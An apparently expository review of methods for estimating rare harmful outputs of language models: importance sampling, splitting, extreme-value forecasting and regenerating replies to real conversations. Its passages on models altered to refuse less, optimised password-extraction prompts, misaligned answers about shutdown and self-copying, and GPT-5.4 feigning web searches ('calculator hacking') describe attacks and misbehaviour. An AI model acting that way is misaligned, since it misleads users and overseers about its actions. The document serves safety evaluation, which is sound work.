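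The choice of what to alter also matters. On fifty-token outputs, versions that only shifted the model's activations or adjusted its final token scores gave larger errors than the researchers' method, and they lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement became stricter. A simple shift may be unable to raise the probabilities of many different bad outputs evenly. These results don't show that the proposals for the StrongREJECT questions were poor, because those used a different kind of shift and targeted much more common events.

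### Extrapolating from partly altered models

An evaluator can also estimate the rate of bad outputs without importance weights, using the original model and a version that rarely refuses. The evaluator builds a series of mixtures of the two by averaging, in different proportions, the scores from which each model computes its token probabilities. Bad outputs are common in mixtures close to the version that rarely refuses and become rarer towards the original. The evaluator measures the rate in mixtures where bad outputs are common enough to count, fits a curve, and extrapolates it to the original model.

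For Qwen 3 4B, a small, freely downloadable model, the logarithm of the rate of bad outputs fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the mixture increased. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 outputs from each of three mixtures.

| Share of the original model | Hits in 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 1 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates predicts that the original model produces about 1 bad output in 3,200. The evaluator has drawn only 300 outputs, or somewhat more if finding suitable mixtures took a search.

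The test on Qwen 3 4B started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that the model had refused or failed to answer in all 100 attempts. Some of these requests got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts and the others got none. Extrapolation distinguished the two groups better than importance sampling did. It matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs.

This shows that the predictions put the requests in roughly the right order of risk, but not that the predicted rates are right, since the order would be the same if every prediction were a hundred times too low. Importance sampling was also rather easy to beat in this comparison, because its proposal was the fully altered model. Angell and colleagues had mixed their altered models with the originals and chosen the settings carefully to keep the weights under control.

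The main risk is that the line bends in the part nobody has measured. If the rate in the example above fell tenfold, instead of about threefold, for each further 10 percentage points of the original model, the true rate would be 1 in 100,000, about 30 times lower than predicted. Sampling noise can also distort the prediction. If the 70% mixture had produced three hits instead of one, the prediction would have been 1 in 250, 13 times higher.

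There is some reason to expect a nearly straight line. When the scores are averaged, the logarithm of any text's probability changes linearly with the mixture, except for a correction that makes the token probabilities add up to one. The correction tends to bend the line downwards, while adding up the probabilities of many bad texts tends to bend it upwards. Nothing guarantees that these effects are small or that they cancel out.

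Adding up different texts is especially risky if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 outputs and insults the user once in 10 million. The unsafe version insults users constantly but is no more likely to give dangerous advice. Almost all the bad outputs from the mixtures will be insults, so the line will give a predicted rate of about 1 in 10 million, which is about a hundred times too low.

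Importance sampling from the same unsafe model would usually miss the dangerous advice too, but drawing more outputs would eventually correct the estimate. With extrapolation, more outputs from the same mixtures would only fit the wrong line more precisely. Measuring mixtures closer to the original model can reveal a bend, but this takes more outputs because those mixtures give the dangerous advice less often. Extrapolation is therefore probably most useful for choosing which requests to test more thoroughly.

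### Longer outputs and changing checkpoints

As with outputs reused from an earlier checkpoint, small differences between the models multiply with every token of the output, though not with the tokens of the prompt. Iterative Unalignment still worked well with fifty-token outputs, perhaps because the penalty kept the probabilities close at every step. But fifty tokens are only a few sentences, and an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one run.

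Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, but they explain how the formula could cover reasoning models and longer conversations. The weight must include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer, because the reasoning affects the answer. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of all the model's replies.

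Switching back to the original model after a few tokens keeps the importance weights stable, since only the tokens before the switch affect them. This works if a bad output tends to begin differently from a harmless one, for example when a refusal and a helpful answer have different opening words. It helps much less when an agent goes wrong after two hours of normal work, because the altered model would have to change the agent's choices near the point of failure, and the evaluator may not know where that is.

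These methods also require changing the model's activations or parameters. A developer or anyone using a freely downloadable model can do this, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot.

A proposal that suits one checkpoint may not suit the next, which makes it harder to track a rate through training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* lists the need to learn an additional distribution as a typical drawback of proposal methods, and this need could recur at every checkpoint. Training one Gemma-2 proposal for ten-token outputs takes about 45 minutes. Training a new one at each of 100 checkpoints would take about three days for a single prompt and event, and about 2.7 years for all 313 StrongREJECT questions. At a rate around 1 in 45 million, plain sampling would take far longer, about 78 days for each question at each checkpoint.

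There may be ways to do this with less compute, although Yang and colleagues didn't test any. The estimate stays correct on average if the evaluator keeps an old proposal and calculates the weights with the new checkpoint's probabilities. The evaluator can even reuse the same outputs. If a proposal produces 1,000 outputs and 500 are bad, scoring the bad ones at 100 checkpoints takes 50,000 forward passes, with no further generation or judging. This works better than reusing outputs sampled from an unaltered earlier checkpoint, because hardly any of those would be bad.

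The old proposal will gradually become less suitable as the model changes, and a low effective sample size can show that it needs replacing. But the effective sample size can't reveal a new kind of bad output that the proposal never produces, so an evaluator should build a new proposal from time to time, even if the diagnostics look good. Starting from the previous proposal would probably shorten training but might preserve the same gaps.

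RePULSe already updates its second model throughout training, so that model could serve as a proposal without extra training. Zhao and colleagues could have found many more bad outputs at each checkpoint by sampling from it and reweighting than by plain sampling, but only of the kinds it had learnt to write.

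## Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting gets more bad outputs by choosing which unfinished outputs to continue, without changing the model as importance sampling does. The software pauses generation, copies the partial outputs that have come closest to the rare event, drops some of the others, and then resumes. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

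### One in a million in three steps

Suppose 1 output in a million is bad, and every bad output passes through two earlier stages. One output in 100 reaches the first stage, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those is bad. Plain sampling needs about 100 million outputs to estimate the probability of a bad output with a relative standard error of 10%.

With splitting, the evaluator starts 30,000 outputs, and about 300 reach the first stage. The software makes 100 copies of each, and the model continues all 30,000 copies, which soon differ because the model draws each new token at random. About 300 of them reach the second stage. The software copies those in the same way, and about 300 of the resulting 30,000 outputs are bad. The estimate is the product of the three observed shares.

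If n partial outputs start each step, each share has a relative variance of 99/n. The relative variances of independent factors roughly add, so the product of the three shares has a relative variance of about 297/n. A relative standard error of 10% is a relative variance of 0.01, so n has to be about 30,000, and the model continues about 90,000 partial outputs over the three steps.

Other ways of dividing the same event give different totals.

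| Steps | Probability of each step | Partial outputs per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 89,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 5,400 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues suggests choosing the number of copies so that the expected number of samples stays stable from step to step. In the three-step example, the number of partial outputs would halve at each step with 50 copies instead of 100. Using 200 copies would double both the partial outputs and the computing at each step.

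These figures are for an ideal case in which all partial outputs at a stage have the same chance of going further. Suppose instead that only 3 of the 300 beginnings at the first stage can lead to a bad output. Another sample of 300 might contain one such beginning, or six, so the relative standard error would be at least 58%, however many copies the model continued.

Splitting also needs a score that measures how close a partial output is to the event. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial derivatives, requires every instance of the rare event to score at or above the final level. The estimate would leave out any bad output that never reached that level.

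Such a score is hard to find for text, because judging an output's meaning requires the complete output. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The agent either has or hasn't deleted the data, so every point before the deletion gets the same score. The ideal score would be the probability that the finished output will be bad, but that is too hard to calculate, and training a separate model to predict it requires examples of bad outputs, which are rare.

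### Partial outputs with weights

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* adapts a form of splitting from physics that gives estimates that are correct on average even if the score is poor.

1. Start N empty outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial outputs into bins, so that those with similar prospects of ending badly are together.
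4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the bin's partial outputs at random, in proportion to their weights, and allow repeats. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are nearly complete, then let the model finish them without further copying. Add up the weights of the bad ones.

Suppose there are 100 partial outputs with a weight of 0.01 each, and only two look promising. The software gives 50 places to the promising bin and 50 to the other. Each promising partial output now has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each of the others has 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the promising ones end badly and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. With a plain sample of 100 outputs, the estimate can't fall between 0 and 0.01.

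The method is correct on average because the copies of a partial output have, on average, the same total weight as the original. If a partial output has weight w and its bin has total weight W and n places, it gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so their expected total weight is w. This holds however the partial outputs are sorted into bins. Unpromising partial outputs also keep some places, so a reply that turns harmful only at the end can still contribute to the estimate.

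The original model writes every token, so the weights don't depend on ratios of token probabilities. This avoids the problem of importance weights becoming more uneven as outputs get longer. But the evaluator still has to sort the partial outputs well, or the estimate will vary more from run to run than it would with plain sampling.

Liu, Didier and colleagues tried two ways of sorting partial outputs. One was to score the unfinished text with the judge, but the score is not very informative when the text is only a few words long. The other was to group partial outputs with similar activations. Earlier research had found that activations can contain early signs of whether a reply will be unsafe. They preferred to sort by activations at first and by the judge's score later.

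### What the method gained

The first test used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The prompt was about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room, and a classifier labeled each continuation as toxic or not. The reference rate for this test, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from only 13 toxic stories. The reported results cover 40 runs of 14,336 samples each.

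The gain in the table is the number of plain outputs needed to match the precision of one Weighted Ensemble output. A value below 1 means plain sampling was better.

| How the software sorted partial stories | Toxic share of final stories | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over all tokens, then judge | 77% | 2.16 |
| Latest token's activations from two layers, then judge | 54% | 2.02 |
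| Latest token's activations from one layer, then judge | 54% | 1.01 |
| Judge throughout | 97% | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.1% | 0.18 |

Sorting by the judge's score throughout produced the most toxic stories but gave worse estimates than plain sampling, probably because the early scores were misleading. The software then dropped many beginnings that could have led to a toxic story and gave their weight to others in the same bin. Most runs' estimates were too low, but occasionally a toxic story with a large weight made the estimate far too high.

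Even the best version was imprecise, with a standard deviation about one and a half times the average of its estimates. Reducing that to 10% of the average would take about 3.7 million outputs, compared with 8.1 million for plain sampling. An evaluator tracking this one prompt across 100 checkpoints at that precision would need 370 million outputs instead of 810 million, if the rate of bad outputs stayed similar.

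The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, didn't reveal this. It was 752 for the best version, which would suggest a relative error of about 4% if the toxic stories were independent, but many of them were probably continuations of the same few beginnings. It's therefore safer to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates than to rely on the weights from one run.

The gain of 2.16 is uncertain. If the 40 estimates followed a bell curve, its 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.2. The real interval is probably wider, because a few estimates were much higher than the rest. The gain was also the best result among several ways of sorting, so part of it may be luck.

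Liu and colleagues compared their method with two that change the distribution the samples come from. One was the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues had used on harmful requests. The other, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), trains a guide to help select partial texts based on how they are likely to end. On the cabinet prompt, the spread of the two methods' estimates corresponds to gains of about 0.6 and 0.5, so both did worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also compared how far each method's average was from the reference rate, but this comparison means little because the reference has a standard error of 28%, and even the average of the best method's 40 estimates has one of about 25%.

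The second test used StrongREJECT questions, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the spread expected from plain samples of the same size, calculated from the reference rates.

| Topic of the question | Reference rate | Weighted Ensemble average | Spread between runs | Expected spread, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
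| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Splitting adds little at the first two rates, because a plain sample of 1,024 already contains dozens of harmful replies. It seems to have helped with the rarest event, although a spread calculated from five runs is very rough. Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference rates than the other two methods on all three questions. However, importance sampling was a weak baseline on the hate and harassment question, because its proposal produced harmful outputs only 1.9% of the time, half the original model's rate.

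The method has a clearer advantage if the definition of a bad output changes after sampling. In another experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for the same stored stories, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The best Weighted Ensemble estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference, while those from the two other methods were about 60% too low. The other two methods sampled from distributions built to produce the most toxic stories, so they drew too few of the milder ones. A developer who improves the judge halfway through training could therefore apply the new version to old Weighted Ensemble samples, just as they could with plain samples. The estimates would still be correct on average, but could be imprecise if the new definition covers something unrelated to the original sorting.

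### Rewriting complete texts

Another way to reach a rare event gradually is to start with a complete text and change it step by step. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from physics to do this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. The software cuts the text at a random point and the model writes a new ending. Whether the new version replaces the old one depends on its score. A version with a higher score always replaces the old one, and a version whose score is lower by d replaces it with probability e^(−bd), where b sets how strongly the process favours high scores.

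After many steps, each text y turns up with a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(b × score of y)

The researchers ran the process with ten values of b in each direction, starting with weak ones, then corrected for the bias. Each value of b has an unknown scaling factor, which they estimated from the overlap between the samples and from 200,000 ordinary outputs.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested this on a TinyStories model with eight million parameters. One of the scores was a readability index based on the length of words and sentences, so the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. Plain sampling and the rewriting process each used roughly 400 million tokens per score. The plain sample contained few or no texts with extreme scores, while the rewriting process produced many. A summary of the paper for the ICML machine learning conference claims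 that eight million generations are enough to study texts estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

Plain sampling could not confirm such a small probability. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates for extreme scores changed by nearly their full size. They conclude that these estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. A text can also get an extreme score for the wrong reason. One of the stories scored as least readable was about an animal named "Trurururu" and repeated "ru" dozens of times. It counted as difficult because the index treated the repeated syllables as a very long word.

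Yang and colleagues tested the approach against their own method, Iterative Unalignment, on events whose probabilities they had checked independently. They report that rewriting produced no hits for events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They say this is because small changes to a text rarely reach isolated groups of texts very different from the starting point.

The two results are compatible. A story can become harder to read a little at a time, as each new ending adds a longer word or sentence. But if the event is that a particular word appears, and the score only records whether it has, every text without the word gets the same score, and the process has no basis for choosing among them. Dorman and colleagues say that a property that is zero for most texts needs a smoother substitute score. Their method is therefore best suited to qualities that vary by degree, which leaves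 out many of the failures that matter for safety.

### When the chance lies in the prompt

With greedy decoding, only the choice of prompt is random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton estimated how often small models would answer a random prompt with a particular token.

The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than models in practical use have. The researchers used eight kinds of random prompt, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish text, and drew each token of a prompt independently. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At the lower end, a reference value comes from about four occurrences of the token, so its relative standard error is nearly 50%.

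Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no hits. The researchers compared four methods.

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, described earlier, changes how common each prompt token is. It treats the positions in the prompt separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes a prompt one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that only work together.
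- Quadratic Logit Decomposition looks at the activations from which the model computes its final scores. It splits each set into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts provide about 4.3 billion artificial examples. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.
- Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's score is behind the highest score, and fits a bell curve to the gap.

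Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Changing prompts one token at a time worked better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

The two methods that use activations were less accurate, but they don't need to find a prompt that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton show why this could matter using a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Importance sampling would return zero because finding an input that gives a particular result is practically impossible, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the results as random.

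Parulekar and Liu questioned how the 2024 comparison scored the methods. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate with a fitted formula, ax^c + b, in which b turns a zero into a small positive number. They fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Someone estimating a rare risk in practice doesn't have those probabilities and so can't make this adjustment, and the importance sampling methods would look worse without it.

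Parulekar and Liu replaced the penalty with one that stays finite at zero and can treat overestimates and underestimates differently. They also applied splitting to the activations, where the gap between the target token's score and its strongest competitor's is a natural measure of progress. The method starts with activations from ordinary prompts, discards those furthest from the target, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. It repeats this until the target token scores highest, then multiplies the fractions that survived each step to get its estimate.

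With about equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With a much larger penalty for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because it tended to overestimate. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a missed risk would do more harm than a false alarm.

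Splitting activations, unlike splitting texts, requires a formula for how likely the changed activations are, because they don't come from actual prompts. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to ordinary activations, and its errors at the extremes made some estimates far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal prompts. Running the procedure for longer can't correct this, because it would estimate the wrong probability more precisely.

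### Random prompts for large models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to random prompts without looking inside the models they tested. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and uses a small helper model's vocabulary to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The rare events were replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both waste computing power, and both can be measured with a score that rises gradually.

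The software tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It makes small random changes to the numbers underlying these prompts and keeps a change only if the new reply still reaches the current level. Each further level takes 900 new replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching the last level was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, based on 3,700 replies in total.

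In the ideal case, that estimate would have a relative standard error of about 17%. Plain sampling would need around 100,000 replies to match it. The real error is larger because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from. In four comparisons on other settings, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

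The estimates depend heavily on how the software makes the prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a very long reply was 54.5% when the model's own vocabulary shaped the prompts and 0.93% when the vocabulary of a small helper model, a Qwen, did. The researchers say that neither figure estimates how often users would see such a reply. The method is better for comparisons. A developer comparing checkpoints should use the same helper model throughout, because prompts shaped by each checkpoint's own vocabulary would change along with the model.

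### Training a model to lower the estimate

A good estimate could also help remove the behaviour it measures. Wu and Hilton suggest adjusting a model's parameters to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to the adversarial training developers already do, which finds prompts that trigger the behaviour and trains the model on them. Methods that extrapolate from activations could in principle lower the probability without finding such a prompt.

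When the chance lies in the output, the direction of the adjustment follows from the definition of the rate:

∇r(x) = the sum of p(y | x) × ∇log p(y | x) over all bad outputs y

Weighted Ensemble sampling can estimate this sum because it produces bad outputs, each with a weight that can be used in place of its probability. The training software would lower each bad output's probability in proportion to its weight. RePULSe does something similar with outputs from its second model.

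The estimate would have to take little compute, because the model changes after every training step. The SmolLM run described earlier had 1,600 batches and took at most 8 million forward passes to generate its outputs. Estimating after every batch with the 65,536 passes Wu and Hilton used would add 105 million, about 13 times as many, for a single target token. Estimating after every hundredth batch would add only about one million, but most training steps would then use an out-of-date estimate.

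It would also have to be accurate for the models that training produces, not just for the original one. As with scoring known texts, training can lower the estimate while bad outputs that the estimate misses become more common. Quadratic Logit Decomposition has a similar problem, because training might change how the two parts of the activations vary together and so lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. A developer who trains against an estimate therefore needs a different method to check the result, preferably a plain sample large enough to catch any failure that is still common.

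## From test samples to deployment at scale

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a widely used model answers billions of queries a day. If a model produces bad outputs at an average rate of 1 in a million queries, a million independent queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a billion queries produce about a thousand.

This arithmetic uses only the average rate, but how easily a test can find the failures depends on how the rate varies between prompts. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 yields a bad output 10% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is 1 in a million, but 99% of random sets of 1,000 prompts contain none that can produce a bad output.

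Real models probably have a few risky prompts, more that are slightly risky, and a great many that are nearly safe. If so, the riskiest prompts in a small test may partly indicate what a larger set would contain.

### Forecasting from the highest rates

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this hint into a method. Let Q(n) be the per-prompt rate that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest rate is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest estimates Q(100). A deployment with 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including a prompt at or above Q(100,000), a rate the test can't measure directly.

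The researchers convert each rate p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is higher for higher rates. Rates of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 become −2.63, −2.22 and −1.53. They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows

ln S = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

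(The paper prints the first of these with the wrong sign in front of b.) The paper finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to a larger n to get the forecast.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the chance of exceeding a high score x is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β) for some constants μ and β, so its logarithm is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute grows. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try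 the method, but it doesn't prove that the line is straight.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts in a test of 1,000 have rates of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have rates of at least 1 in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −1.41, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%.

| Number of prompts, n | Rate that one prompt in n reaches |
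|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If this line held exactly, the average rate would be about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of the bad outputs would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and over a quarter from the riskiest 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who drew one output from each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no bad outputs.

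### How far the forecasts held

Measuring such low rates by plain sampling would take far too many outputs, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of a specific text instead. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and wrote one short answer to each. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer. The researchers then used one forward pass per prompt to calculate the probability of that exact answer. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had completed only the first stage of training.

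They split the prompts into small test sets and larger "deployment" sets to check each forecast against the actual result. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test and used it to predict the highest ones. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
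|---|---|---|
| Highest per-prompt rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a rate above a set threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of one key word in the answer, because the full answers were rarely likely enough to cross a threshold. The bell curve is especially inaccurate in this row. Its shape depends mostly on typical prompts, so it can underestimate the highest rates, and even a moderate underestimate of those rates leads to an enormous underestimate of how many prompts exceed a threshold.

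For the highest rate, 72% of the forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large errors may not matter in practice, because some of the exact answers had probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the line gave them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

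An exact sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 outputs per prompt and counted those containing the key word. The forecast of the highest rate was off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt had a rate above 50% but at least one deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

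Those rates were much higher than in the first experiment, and the larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts. Sampling also adds an error that scoring doesn't, because the prompts with the highest observed shares rank there partly by chance. If 1,000 prompts all have a true rate of 1% and each gets 100 outputs, the highest observed share will usually be 5% or 6%. A line fitted to the top ten would then rise towards rates that no prompt has. Drawing fresh outputs from the top prompts before fitting would remove most of this error.

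The method can also forecast misbehaviour on harmless questions. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions that set up a model as, say, a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer needs the forecast most when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, a much smaller advantage.

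### A kind of failure that the test doesn't contain

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors come from. They first found that the forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction for an error, even if the straight-line assumption is exactly right. In the example above, the highest rate among 100,000 prompts would typically be about 2.5%, but a forecast with the average amount of error would be 5.9%. One cause is the random scatter of the ten points, which tends to make the line rise too steeply as n grows. The tendency to forecast too high fits Jones and colleagues' results, in which forecasts were too low only a third of the time.

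The second finding is more worrying. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and none of the test prompts are of that kind, the forecast can be far too low. With a share ε of such prompts, m test prompts and N deployment prompts, the chance that the test contains none and the deployment at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a certain kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will include none of that kind while a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. In that case, a line fitted to the test results describes only how risk grows among ordinary prompts, and the test data give no sign that another kind exists.

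To make the forecast more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself, reducing the squared difference between the forecast and the highest risks in a larger set of prompts. Without a constraint, this training can make a model predictable by making it worse. In one illustration, the forecast became accurate, but the highest probability of revealing a secret rose from about 93% to 98%. In their main experiments, they therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt.

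They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and about 1 in 300 ended in a string of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three. Fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. Training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 20, though it made leaks about as unlikely as the fine-tuning did.

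The gain nearly disappeared on the larger Qwen3-8B, where the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.44 (standard error 0.24 over three runs). The original forecasts were already better for this model, so there was less to improve.

The remedy also requires knowing about the rare failure in advance. The passwords in the final test were new, but the model had trained on the same kind of optimised attack. A developer who knows about an attack can test the model on it separately and weight the result by how often they expect it to occur, which is simpler than retraining the model.

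Scores on ordinary conversations don't all follow the straight line either. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, using five scores, including reply length and toxicity. When they forecast from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four scores and too low for the fifth. The line's reliability therefore depends on what a developer is measuring.

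### Average and worst-case harm on unseen questions

Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates to predict both average and worst-case harm on questions they hadn't tested. Unlike scoring, their method doesn't require specifying a harmful text.

An average over many questions can be fairly accurate even when each estimate has a fair amount of random error, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A worst-case forecast, however, depends on about ten questions, so a single bad estimate can put a harmless question among them or leave out a dangerous one.

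### Regenerating replies to real conversations

Neither kind of prediction is reliable if the test prompts don't resemble what users will ask. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the old reply and generates a new one with the model it plans to release, so it doesn't have to write test prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data.

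A judge model checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After the release, the same judge checked the new model's real replies, so any consistent mistakes the judge made would affect both the forecast and the measured rate.

This plan generates one output per prompt, which is the most efficient way to estimate an average rate but can't show which prompts have high rates. With the same 100,000 outputs, a developer could instead generate 100 replies to each of 1,000 conversations, then fit Jones and colleagues' line. That would give some information about the riskiest prompts, but a less precise average.

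The predicted and observed rates agreed fairly well. Across 60 comparisons, their logarithms had a correlation of 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Much of that correlation may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used results on "challenging prompts", which had led earlier models to misbehave, and covered only nine kinds of disallowed content. The table gives the number of categories in which regeneration was more accurate.

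| Change in the real rate | Against the previous model's rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| 1.5-fold or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Regeneration was mainly useful when the rate changed. Across the releases, when a rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, regeneration predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The researchers found no evidence for a preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change, and can't detect a new problem from the previous model's rate.

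The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, 21 times as many. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases at the observed rate.

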